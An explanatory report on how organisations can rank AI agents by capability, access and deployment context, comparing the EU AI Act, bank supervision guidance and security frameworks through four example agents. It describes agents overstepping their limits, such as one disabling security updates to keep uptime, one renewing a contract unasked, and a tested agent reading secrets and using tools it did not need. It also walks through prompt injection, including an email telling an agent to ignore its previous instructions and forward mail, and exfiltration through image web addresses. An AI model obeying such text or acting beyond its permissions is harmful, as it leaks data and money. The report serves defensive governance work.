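# Ranking AI agents by what they can do and what they can reach

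## What an AI agent is and what can be ranked

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal. For example, an agent can open an invoice, compare it with the order and pay it, while a chatbot might answer a question about the invoice. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, and an organisation that runs dozens of them has to decide which ones need the strictest controls. One method ranks agents by deployment context, meaning the sector, purpose and setting in which each one operates. Another ranks them by what they can accomplish in tests (capability) and which payment systems, customer records and networks they can reach (access).

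The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, says there is no consensus on what an agent is, but that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps. The repeated steps are essential, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds a model, classes a system that answers once and stops as a generator, not an agent.

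### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with an expense claim. An employee asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent does not have the cap amount, so it asks the employee whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the employee agrees, it reads the policy, revises its plan and continues, although no programmer wrote these steps in advance.

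The model at the centre of an AI agent takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next, as *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, points out. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, describes this loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task history and any stored notes. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness extracts the request, checks it against its permission rules, runs it and adds the result to the history. The loop repeats until the task ends or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. When an agent makes a payment, the model only writes the request and other software carries it out, so the organisation can intervene between the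 two steps.

Tools are the actions an agent can take, such as searching the web, querying a database, sending a message, or running code. They range from narrow to very broad. IMDA singles out the computer-use agent, whose main tool is a computer and browser, so it can do anything a person at the same machine could do by clicking and typing.

Many tools also need credentials, the secret keys or tokens that prove an agent's identity to another system. A credential can give an agent access to far more than its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An attacker who steals such a credential can act under the agent's name, and the logs will look normal.

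The harness also provides memory by saving notes, files or summaries and adding them to later prompts. An agent with lasting memory can carry sensitive data from one session to the next, and text that an attacker plants in that memory can steer the agent long afterwards.

An agent's performance depends on both the model and the harness, because the harness controls what the model sees and which tools it may call. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, scored 48.1% on a coding test called HumanEval without an iterative loop and 95.1% with one, beating the more advanced GPT-4 without a loop. A newer benchmark, WildClawBench, makes a cleaner comparison by changing the harness while keeping the tasks and workspace constant, and Liu reports that the same task can then produce different results. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*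 (2026) adds that developers now train leading models with specific harnesses in the loop, which ties the two together more closely. An inventory that records only the model behind each agent therefore leaves out much of what an organisation needs to rank.

### Five properties that can change separately

An agent's five properties can vary independently, though discussions of agent risk often conflate them. Each change to the expense agent in the table alters one property and leaves the other four unchanged.

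| Property | Meaning | A change to the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the agent can accomplish, as tests show it, with the tools it has | A stronger model replaces the old one and resolves flagged claims that the old one abandoned |
| Access | The systems, data, money and networks the agent can in fact reach, whether or not its task needs them | The employee moves the agent from a personal phone to a laptop inside the company network, where it can read more files |
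| Permission | What the agent may do to something it can reach, such as read, change, delete, send or pay | An administrator lets it edit the expense policy, which it could previously only read |
| Autonomy | How far the agent acts without a person approving each step | The employee switches off the confirmation before each submission |
| Deployment context | The sector, purpose and setting in which the agent is used | The finance department starts using the agent's categories to choose employees for fraud investigations |

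The fraud investigations involve no technical change, but they make the possible consequences more serious for every employee who files a claim. A ranking based on context alone would move the agent up for that reason but miss the other four changes.

The properties often change together. A computer-use tool widens access and permission in one step, and a stronger model may find a route to a system that nobody had thought reachable. Distinguishing the properties is still useful. Reavis (2026) argues in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* that autonomy alone does not determine risk, because the same freedom is riskier over financial transactions than over easily reversed actions. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also warns against confusing access with policy. A rule that an agent should modify only development systems is meaningless if the agent can get into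 the live ones and nothing stops it. Some scoring schemes, such as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), rate autonomy, authority to act, system reach and data sensitivity as separate dimensions.

"Capability" is the word most likely to cause confusion. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (the Singapore framework from here on) from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. The paper defines capabilities as the actions a system can autonomously execute over the tools and resources it has access to, so the term includes access, permission and a good deal of autonomy. It focuses on actions because a list of actions stays useful for longer than a list of tools. Many different search tools do the same job, while a single connector to the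 code-hosting service GitHub allows many different actions. IMDA likewise gives "capabilities" as another name for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow.

The sections that follow use "capability" in the narrower sense given in the table, which allows for differences between agents that have the same tools. In the Singapore framework's sense, two agents with the same payment tool and spending limit have the same capability to make payments. But one of them, with a stronger model, may work out that it can split a large bill into several small ones, while the other may not. Only a test would reveal this difference.

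### How an agent comes to do harm

Access matters partly because an agent does not always act for its owner. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the harness puts the user's request and the fetched material into the same prompt, and the model cannot always tell which parts to obey. Anthropic's example is an agent that searches a user's inbox and finds an email telling it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply, which would let an attacker obtain the messages by sending an email, without needing a password.

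NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, lists this attack, which it calls indirect prompt injection, among the risks specific to agents. Anthropic ties the danger to two things an organisation can inspect. More open surroundings give an attacker more places to leave a message, and more tools let the attacker do more once the message works. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors traffic and brings in outside testers, but even though it sells agents, it says these measures together are no guarantee.

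Plain requests can do similar damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which its permissions allow even though the insider has no right to delete them. Security specialists call this a confused deputy.

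An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. NIST's notice also covers models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. In an example from the joint guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. Whether the cause is an attack or a bad plan, the agent can damage only what it can reach and alter, so the ranking should include access alongside any estimate of how likely the agent is to go wrong.

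### Why organisations rank agents

An organisation with limited staff cannot study each agent in depth and have a person approve each action. Khoo and colleagues accept tailored assessments of every system as an interim measure but call them unsustainable in the long run. IMDA considers continuous human oversight impractical at scale. Adding more approvals can even weaken oversight. Anthropic reports that when a task needs dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out the repeated prompts.

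Treating all agents alike does not solve the shortage. In *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), a press release from the advisory firm Gartner, analyst Shiva Varma says uniform controls can be too strict for simple agents, which slows work and encourages staff to build their own out of sight, or too loose for agents that act alone. Varma also told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that many teams discover a tool can do things it shouldn't only when they expand it or put it into production. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps found only after incidents. The release gives no method for that number, and Gartner sells advice on the subject, so the forecast deserves little weight, but the argument about uniform controls does not depend on it.

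The six cyber agencies take a more cautious position, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Following that advice also requires some kind of ranking, since somebody has to decide which tasks qualify.

Any such ranking goes out of date. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do everything the agent can, including approve payments. Liu and colleagues tell users of the TrustX framework to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change.

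An organisation also has to say whether its ranking takes controls into account. Inherent risk is the risk before controls are considered, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk from agents even under several controls, partly because filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones. Choosing controls by residual risk would be circular, because a tightly controlled agent would score low and the low score would then be a reason to lift the controls. Inherent risk is the better guide to how strict the controls should be, and residual risk is the better guide to whether the agent should run at all. A spending limit can count as a control or as part of what the agent may do, so scores are comparable only if assessors treat such limits the same way for every agent.

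### Four example agents

Imagine a company that runs four agents and has time to examine only one or two of them closely.

The **CV screener** reads job applications and drafts a shortlist, which a recruiter checks. It cannot change anything and has no external network access. Applicants write the text it reads, so a hidden line in a CV could push a weak candidate up the list, though the recruiter has a chance to catch it. Even without an attack, a poor shortlist can keep a good applicant from getting the job.

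The **marketing assistant** reads customer records and incoming email, browses the web, sends email and buys advertisements with a company card, all without approval. Any stranger can put text in front of it, and it can read the data an attacker would want and send it out.

The **invoice payer** pays approved suppliers up to €500 an invoice without sign-off. It cannot add payees or reach the internet. The limit does not cap the total, so a hundred wrong payments of €500 would come to €50,000. The money could go only to approved suppliers, which should make it easier to recover.

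The **test coder** runs a strong model in a test environment whose network reaches the internet, although the company labels the environment isolated. Anyone who ranks this agent from the label will wrongly record that it has no external access.

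## Ranking by deployment context

The company in the example could start by ranking its four agents according to what it uses them for. Someone writes down each agent's purpose, looks it up in a list of sensitive uses and assigns the duties that go with the entry. One person with the list and a description of each agent could probably finish in an afternoon, because nobody has to test a model or inspect a credential.

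The best-known list of this kind is in the European Union's AI Act, a law in force since August 2024. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

### How the EU AI Act classifies a system

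The lookup starts from the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning any use outside that purpose. The provider makes the first assessment, and national authorities supervise it.

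The assessor then checks the purpose against the banned practices in Article 5, such as social scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, adds bans from 2 December 2026 on systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Even if the system is meant for something else, a provider breaks these bans if the system's design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

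A system that passes this check is still high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in areas such as education, employment and biometrics. The employment entry covers placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. According to the Act, as quoted by the legal services firm Legal Nodes, these systems are included because they may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. The entry has no condition about the tools or data a system can reach.

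Some Annex III systems escape the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, gives four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
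- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the Annex III list.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so none of these grounds applies to it. A provider that claims an exemption must still document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, meet data quality standards, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The 2026 amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because the technical standards and national authorities that the rules depend on were not ready.

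The amendment also clarifies that a system already in use before its date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, so providers will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

### Testing and general-purpose models

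Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system in those conditions before release if it follows a testing plan. In 2026 the European Union extended this option, previously limited to Annex III systems, to AI in many regulated products. An agent that stays in the laboratory has no rank under the Act, whatever it can reach, although agents have caused real incidents from test environments.

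The Act does consider capability in its separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which most agents run. Under Article 51, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

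The model's developer has these duties, and the classification is the same for every agent that uses the model. A company that ran all four example agents on one model could not use the classification to decide which to examine first. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises agents from the model's developer or a company in the same group, while national authorities supervise other deployers.

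Liu and colleagues, who created the TrustX framework, say the Act fails to consider agentic AI because it predates the spread of agents. The 2026 amendment names agentic AI, but only in a list of technology codes that records which systems an outside assessor is competent to check. The code does not affect whether an agent is high-risk. Agents can still fall under the Act as ordinary AI systems, because its definition covers machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy and produce outputs such as decisions.

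### The four agents under the Act

The CV screener matches Annex III directly, because it filters applications and evaluates candidates. The company might argue that drafting a shortlist is only preparatory, since a recruiter checks it. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reads the draft guidelines as ruling out this argument, because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so cannot change its class. McCann FitzGerald, another law firm, is slightly more open to the argument. Its *Employment Spotlight* says the degree of human involvement can help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory.

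The exemption still looks out of reach. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a recruitment system does not qualify because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. A shortlist has much the same effect. Scoring applicants on how well they would do a job probably also counts as profiling, which would rule out the exemption. A tool that only converted CVs into a common format would have a better claim to it. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the rules may also apply directly to a US or UK company that uses a recruitment tool to assess candidates in the EU.

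Annex III has no entry for marketing, so the marketing assistant is not high-risk, even though it reads customer records and spends money without approval. Its provider still has some transparency duties under Article 50, such as making sure people know they are dealing with AI. If the personnel department asked the assistant to place targeted job advertisements, that use would be listed in Annex III and the assistant could become high-risk, although its tools, permissions and credentials would be the same. The European Commission warns that a deployer who changes a system's purpose in this way may take on the provider's obligations.

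Paying suppliers and writing software are not listed uses. If the company is still developing the test coder, the exclusion for testing may also apply. The agent's internet connection does not affect its class.

| Agent | Purpose | Entry in Annex III | Result under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Shortlisting job applicants | Employment | High-risk |
| Marketing assistant | Promoting products to customers | None, unless it advertises jobs | Transparency duties only |
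| Invoice payer | Paying approved suppliers | None | No high-risk duties |
| Test coder | Writing code in a test environment | None | No high-risk duties, and possibly outside the Act altogether |

The ranking now has one agent at the top and three roughly tied below it. If the company has time to examine only two, the ranking gives it little basis for choosing the second, because an agent that can send customer data to strangers ranks about the same as one that pays known suppliers. Even the top rank has little legal effect for now, since the high-risk duties will not apply to the CV screener until its design changes significantly, provided it is in use before December 2027.

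### Purpose in US bank supervision

US bank supervisors also consider purpose, but they combine it with exposure. The Federal Reserve issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other agencies in April 2026. The guidance covers the statistical models that banks use to estimate values and predict events, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Purpose means what a model is used for and how important that use is. Exposure means how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the portfolio the model affects.

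A model's purpose and exposure together determine how material it is. A bank may need to do little more than identify an immaterial model and watch for changes, while a material one calls for rigorous oversight. The supervisors also consider inherent risk, by which they mean a model's complexity, assumptions and data quality, not its risk before controls.

As Liu and colleagues say, SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI. A footnote in the guidance excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI model remain in scope. The same footnote says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover, so the exclusion does not permit a bank to ignore its agents.

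SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to mandate model risk management. Their claim that its predecessor, SR 11-7, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI is also doubtful, because SR 11-7 dates from 2011. The gap in SR 26-2 may be temporary. KPMG, the accounting and advisory firm, reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

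### The case for context

Discrimination in hiring is the clearest reason to include purpose in a ranking. If the CV screener marks down applicants who took parental leave, they can lose a job despite its narrow access, because the recruiter may never look at anyone not on the shortlist. A map of its credentials and network connections would not reveal the problem, and a stronger model would not necessarily fix it. The screener can do serious harm with very few capabilities, even in the broad sense used by Khoo and colleagues, who write that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. Their framework can still cover this case, since it lists biased decisions among the possible hazards and considers an agent's domain and use.

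Purpose is also easy to declare and to audit. An auditor can compare the provider's description with its sales materials and ask recruiters what they do with the shortlist, without running the agent. Capability tests take specialist skill, and their results can go out of date when someone changes the model or the harness, but such an upgrade doesn't change a hiring tool's purpose. National authorities can also check a claim for exemption by asking for the provider's written assessment. Still, providers have an incentive to describe their products narrowly, so an auditor has to check more than the provider's documents.

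The same error also does more harm in some domains than in others. An agent that occasionally misreads a document might be tolerable for sorting marketing enquiries but dangerous for summarising a patient's allergies. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies similarly note that the same kind of model can present different risks at two banks, and that even a sound and accurate model becomes risky if someone misapplies it. An assessor who knows only that an agent can read a folder of documents cannot tell whether misreading them would waste ten minutes or deny someone treatment.

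These arguments show that a ranking needs context, but not that context is enough. Context works unusually well in the hiring case because the harm comes from the task the company declared.

### The case against context alone

Ranking by deployment context works best for a system that does one job. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, contrasts agents built on language models with self-driving cars and chess engines, which also act in a loop but handle a much narrower range of tasks. An agent with a browser and a company login could write an advertisement and screen job applicants on the same day.

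The European Commission's draft solution is to look at how the provider presents the product. If the provider offers it for many uses and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the intended purpose includes them and the system is high-risk, particularly where its capabilities make those uses feasible. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote such uses.

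This closes an obvious loophole but does not help much with ranking. A general-purpose agent with an open-ended description goes into the high-risk class whether it can read one folder or operate a company's payment system. The provider can take it out of that class by stating clear and consistent limits in all its materials, even if the agent's reach stays the same.

A more serious objection is that a label does not limit what a credential can reach. The calendar bot in the cyber agencies' guidance had a harmless purpose and far too much access. A prompt injection could make the marketing assistant forward customer records, regardless of the purpose the company had declared. Under the Act, that would be a use outside the intended purpose. A provider could make "no network access" a condition of use, which would give an auditor something to check. Somebody would still have to inspect the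 network, because a label of this kind can be wrong, as the test coder's already is.

Legislators wrote the Act to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not to help a company secure its payment system, so it shouldn't be blamed for the tie among the other three agents. But a company that uses Annex III as its internal ranking also takes on the list's limits. A data leak or a run of wrong payments would harm the company even if the agent responsible had no high-risk duties.

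Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share, rather than by purpose. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and the deploying organisation cannot use many of the available controls. Their report is about failures that arise between agents, so it does not cover everything a company needs to rank.

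Its tiers would nevertheless separate two agents that rank almost equally under Annex III. The marketing assistant may receive emails from other companies' agents, while the invoice payer has no route to the internet. But the company can assign the right tiers only if it knows what its agents are connected to. If it trusted the label on the test environment, it would put the test coder under singular governance, even though that agent can encounter anything on the internet.

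### A scheme that combines purpose and access

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, a classification for AI at the university, includes both sensitive uses and technical reach. Staff must classify each system before deployment and update the result as its capabilities change. The description of each risk level is mostly about data and actions:

- **Low:** systems that provide internal information, handle only low-risk data and can search or summarise it but not change it.
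- **Moderate:** systems that analyse internal business data, inform decisions and use tools in a limited way within a defined workflow.
- **High:** systems whose tool calls affect sensitive data, that work across core university systems without human oversight, or that can take actions which are hard to reverse.

Stanford's examples for the High level take purpose into account, much as Annex III might, and include admissions screening, financial aid decisions, medical diagnosis aids and employment functions. Stanford also categorizes each agent by where it acts and who receives its output. An individual agent works under one person's credentials, and the main risk is that sensitive data leaks through prompts or attachments. An internal workflow agent often has elevated privileges, so a mistake or a prompt injection can do damage at scale. An external-facing agent deals with people such as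 applicants, patients and donors, which exposes the university to legal claims and public embarrassment.

If the example company treated its own records as Stanford treats sensitive university data, the CV screener would rank High because it performs an employment function. The marketing assistant would also rank High because it can send customer data outside the company, and nobody can reliably recall an email. The invoice payer would probably rank High too, because it pays suppliers without approval and the company might struggle to get the money back. This improves on the Annex III lookup, which gave the marketing assistant and the invoice payer no high-risk duties. But the company has time to examine only two agents, and it still can't tell which two of these three to choose.

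The levels can also overlap, because an agent belongs to a level if it has any of the features in that level's description. An agent that handles only low-risk data but can take irreversible actions therefore matches both Low and High. Stanford University gives no rule for such cases, but the cautious choice is to assign the higher level.

The test coder is the hardest to place. Stanford's examples apply only to systems that touch administrative data, high-risk data or health information, and a properly isolated test environment might hold none of these. With a live internet connection, however, the agent could take irreversible actions on outside systems, which would be enough for High. Its level therefore depends on whether the test environment is connected to the internet, which the company has recorded wrongly.

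## Finding out what an agent can reach

The test coder's internet connection went unnoticed because of the label "isolated". To rank its agents by access, the company needs an inventory of what each one can actually reach. Building it takes five steps: finding every agent, naming its owner, listing its tools and credentials, working out which permissions are effective, and testing the result.

### Listing agents, owners and credentials

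OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends keeping an inventory of both pilot and production agents. The inventory should list each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Pilots belong in the inventory because they can hold the same live credentials as production agents.

Asking each department for its agents will miss the ones that staff built without telling anyone. The company can also check its identity system for applications that employees have authorised, its bills to see who pays for AI models, and its network logs to see which machines call them. It should also list any credential that nobody can match to an agent, because the credential may still work.

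Each agent then needs a named owner who understands its purpose, access and expected behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact*. If an agent has no owner, an assessor can see that it reads supplier contracts but has nobody to ask whether it still should.

For each tool, the assessor records the functions it offers, the credential it uses and the account behind that credential. The location of the harness also matters. OpenAI notes that a harness on an employee's laptop may run commands and open files on that laptop, even if the model runs on a provider's servers.

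The tool list of a computer-use agent might contain a single entry, "browser", which reveals almost nothing about what the agent can reach. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. A mouse click is a trivial action, but it could confirm a transfer in a browser where an employee has logged in to the payroll system. The assessor should therefore list every account open on the machine.

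### Access that nobody meant to grant

An agent that runs under an employee's account can open everything the employee can. A finance manager who sets up an agent to sort receipts may also give it access to the salary files, because the manager can read them.

Agents can also inherit access from the machine they run on, which Goel (2026) calls ambient authority in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*. In Goel's example, an agent runs in a container (a closed-off space for running software) that also holds the keys to the company's cloud storage. The agent can use those keys even if nobody listed storage among its tools.

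Goel, who works at Microsoft, tested an agent built on GPT-5.1. It had five tools, including one that runs any command and one that makes web requests. He ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. In one scenario, the agent accessed secrets in its environment in all ten runs. In another, it used the command tool in four of ten runs, although the task needed only the file tools. Because Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these risks and ran each only ten times on one model, this test cannot show how common the risks are elsewhere. The results are still reason enough to search an agent's environment for credentials, whether or not any tool refers to them.

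Shared service accounts cause the opposite problem to inherited user rights. A service account belongs to a piece of software and often has broad rights because many people depend on it. Someone who asks an agent to fetch a document through one may receive a file they could not open themselves. If several agents share the account, each has all the rights that any of them needed, and a log that records only the account name cannot show which agent acted.

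Other access was legitimate when it was granted but is no longer needed. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on an account without handing over the password. The authorisation, called a grant, can last long after the user has forgotten it. Help Net Security describes a hypothetical case in which an employee connects an agent to a spending application to reconcile invoices, then leaves the company. The grant stays active, and the agent keeps reading suppliers' bank details, contract terms and internal approval notes without raising an alarm, because every request looks valid.

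Stopping an agent may not end its access. OpenAI warns that ending a task does not necessarily cancel a token that another service has already received, and that cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. The inventory should therefore record when each grant expires and who can revoke it.

Agents also gain access through other agents and automated processes. Goel gives the example of a coding agent that runs in a restricted container but can start the pipeline that tests and releases the company's software. The pipeline holds credentials for the live systems, so the agent can change them by writing a script and having the pipeline run it, even though its own credentials don't give it access.

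To find access of this kind, the assessor has to note which agents and processes each agent can instruct, and which files or messages it can pass to them. Suppose the invoice payer collects its invoices from a shared folder, and the marketing assistant can save attachments there. The marketing assistant then has some access to payments, even though it has no payment tool on its list. It would have less access than the invoice payer, because it could submit a false invoice but could not choose a new payee. The shared folder also exposes the invoice payer to strangers, since anyone who emails the marketing assistant could get text in front of the invoice payer.

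### Declared and effective permissions

An agent's declared permissions are those listed in a policy or on a settings page, while its effective permissions are those that work when it tries to use them. The two can differ because a request has to pass several checks. The tool has to offer the function, the harness has to allow the call, the credential has to grant the required permission, and the receiving system has to accept the request. An action is possible if at least one route to it passes every check.

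For example, an agent might have an email tool that can only read messages but uses a credential that also allows sending. If the agent also has a command line and can find the credential, it can contact the mail server directly and send any message. An assessor who looked only at the email tool would record the agent as read-only.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, uses a similar distinction to explain why agents do damage. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers harmful actions that follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model go wrong. It divides the causes into three:

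- **Excessive functionality** means that the tools do more than the task needs. A developer wants an agent to read documents, but the chosen tool can also modify and delete them. A tool that the developer tried and abandoned may also remain available.
- **Excessive permissions** means that the account behind a tool has rights the task does not need. A tool meant to read a database might connect through an account that can also add, alter and delete records.
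- **Excessive autonomy** means that the agent can take high-impact actions without a separate check. It might delete a user's documents without asking.

OWASP applies all three to an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer chose a tool that can also send messages, so a prompt injection could make the assistant forward private mail, as in Anthropic's example. A tool that only reads mail would remove the excess functionality. A read-only OAuth grant would remove the excess permission, and having the user press "send" on each draft would remove the excess autonomy. Any one of these could prevent the theft, but only the read-only grant would still work if the agent found a second route to the mail server.

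Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion and incident records agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity supports the project, but his claim fits the other evidence, because excessive agency makes both attacks and ordinary mistakes worse.

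Identifying excess access helps a company decide what to remove, but an agent's rank should depend on all the access it still has. An agent that needs to pay suppliers, for example, can lose the company's money even though its permission to make payments is not excessive.

### Testing the map

An assessor can check effective permissions by using the agent's environment and credentials to attempt both the actions on the list and some that ought to fail. For the test coder, the most useful test is to request an outside web page. For the CV screener, the assessor could try to open a file outside the applications folder. For the invoice payer, the assessor could submit an invoice from a dummy supplier that is not on the approved list. Dummy records are important because an attempt that succeeds has real effects.

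A person can run these tests without involving the model, which makes the results easier to interpret. A model that declines to open a file might still open it later if the request is worded differently, but rewording makes no difference when the file system blocks access.

OpenAI also advises testing tools in combination. A command line and an unrestricted outbound connection may each look acceptable when reviewed separately, but together they can bypass controls placed elsewhere. A company deploying an agent should trace the path from untrusted text to the system it could affect, then confirm that something along the path stops the action.

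A blocked attempt shows only that the agent can't use the route the assessor tried. A correct map of what the agent can reach can also become wrong without anyone at the company changing a setting. For example, a read-only connector may gain a write function when its supplier updates it. OpenAI recommends holding such functions back until the responsible owner has reviewed them, which requires someone to notice the update.

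### Access to payments

"Access to payments" can mean four different rights, and an assessor should record each one separately.

| Right | What the agent can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| See a balance | Read balances and past payments | The information leaks and helps a fraudster choose an amount or a supplier to impersonate |
| Start a payment | Put a payment in the queue | A wrong payment goes out if the approver misses it |
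| Approve a payment | Release a payment from the queue | Money leaves the company and may be hard to recover |
| Change a payee | Add a payee or edit bank details | Later payments go to the wrong account, even though the approver checked the invoice |

An agent that can both start and approve a payment removes the second check. The invoice payer can do both for payments up to its limit. OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious result an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. For the invoice payer, that is a whole run of payments.

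An agent that can change a payee can misdirect money without making a payment, though the right to do so can look clerical. This right may also be hard to find. If the payment system copies account numbers from a supplier database, any agent that can edit the database can redirect payments. The invoice payer cannot add payees, but that protects the company only if no other agent can change the details of approved payees.

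A company card combines several of these rights. With one, the marketing assistant can start and approve a purchase in one step, and any merchant that accepts the card is in effect an approved payee, unless the card issuer or the company restricts the card's use. In this respect, the assistant's payment access is wider than the invoice payer's, even though payments are not its main job.

A payment can also commit the company to a contract. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An inventory should therefore record whether an agent can accept terms, as well as whom it can pay and how much.

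### Access to customer data

The assessor should record how sensitive the customer data is, how much of it the agent can obtain, and whether the agent can read it, change it or both. A list of order numbers needs less protection than medical details or bank accounts. Data can also become more sensitive when combined, since a harmless-looking purchase history may reveal an illness once a name is attached.

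It is easy to underestimate how much data an agent can collect with a tool that returns one customer's record at a time, because the agent can call it thousands of times. Unless the database limits the number of requests, that tool gives access to every record, just as a tool that exports the whole database does. The useful figure for the inventory is therefore how many records the agent could collect in an hour or a day.

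Read access is risky even though reading changes nothing, because nobody can reliably undo a disclosure. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a bad message, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them another way. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the records also go there as part of the prompt, so the inventory should note how long the provider keeps them.

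Changing data causes different problems. If someone notices a wrong address or a deleted account in time, they may be able to restore the record from a backup. An attacker could also use an agent's permission to edit records to plant instructions that another agent reads later.

Customers write part of many records, for example in complaint forms or delivery notes. A customer database can therefore be both private data and a source of untrusted text. An assessor who classes it as a trusted internal system will miss the untrusted text.

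### Access to external networks

Inbound content is any text or image that an outsider can put in front of the agent. The agent can receive it without a network connection. Every CV that the CV screener reads comes from outside the company, although the screener cannot contact anyone.

The ways an agent can send messages out are hard to list because they include more than email. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool able to make a web request can carry stolen data, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. For example, an attacker might tell an agent to add an image to its answer and put a customer's details in the image's web address. When the user's device loads the image, the attacker's server receives the details.

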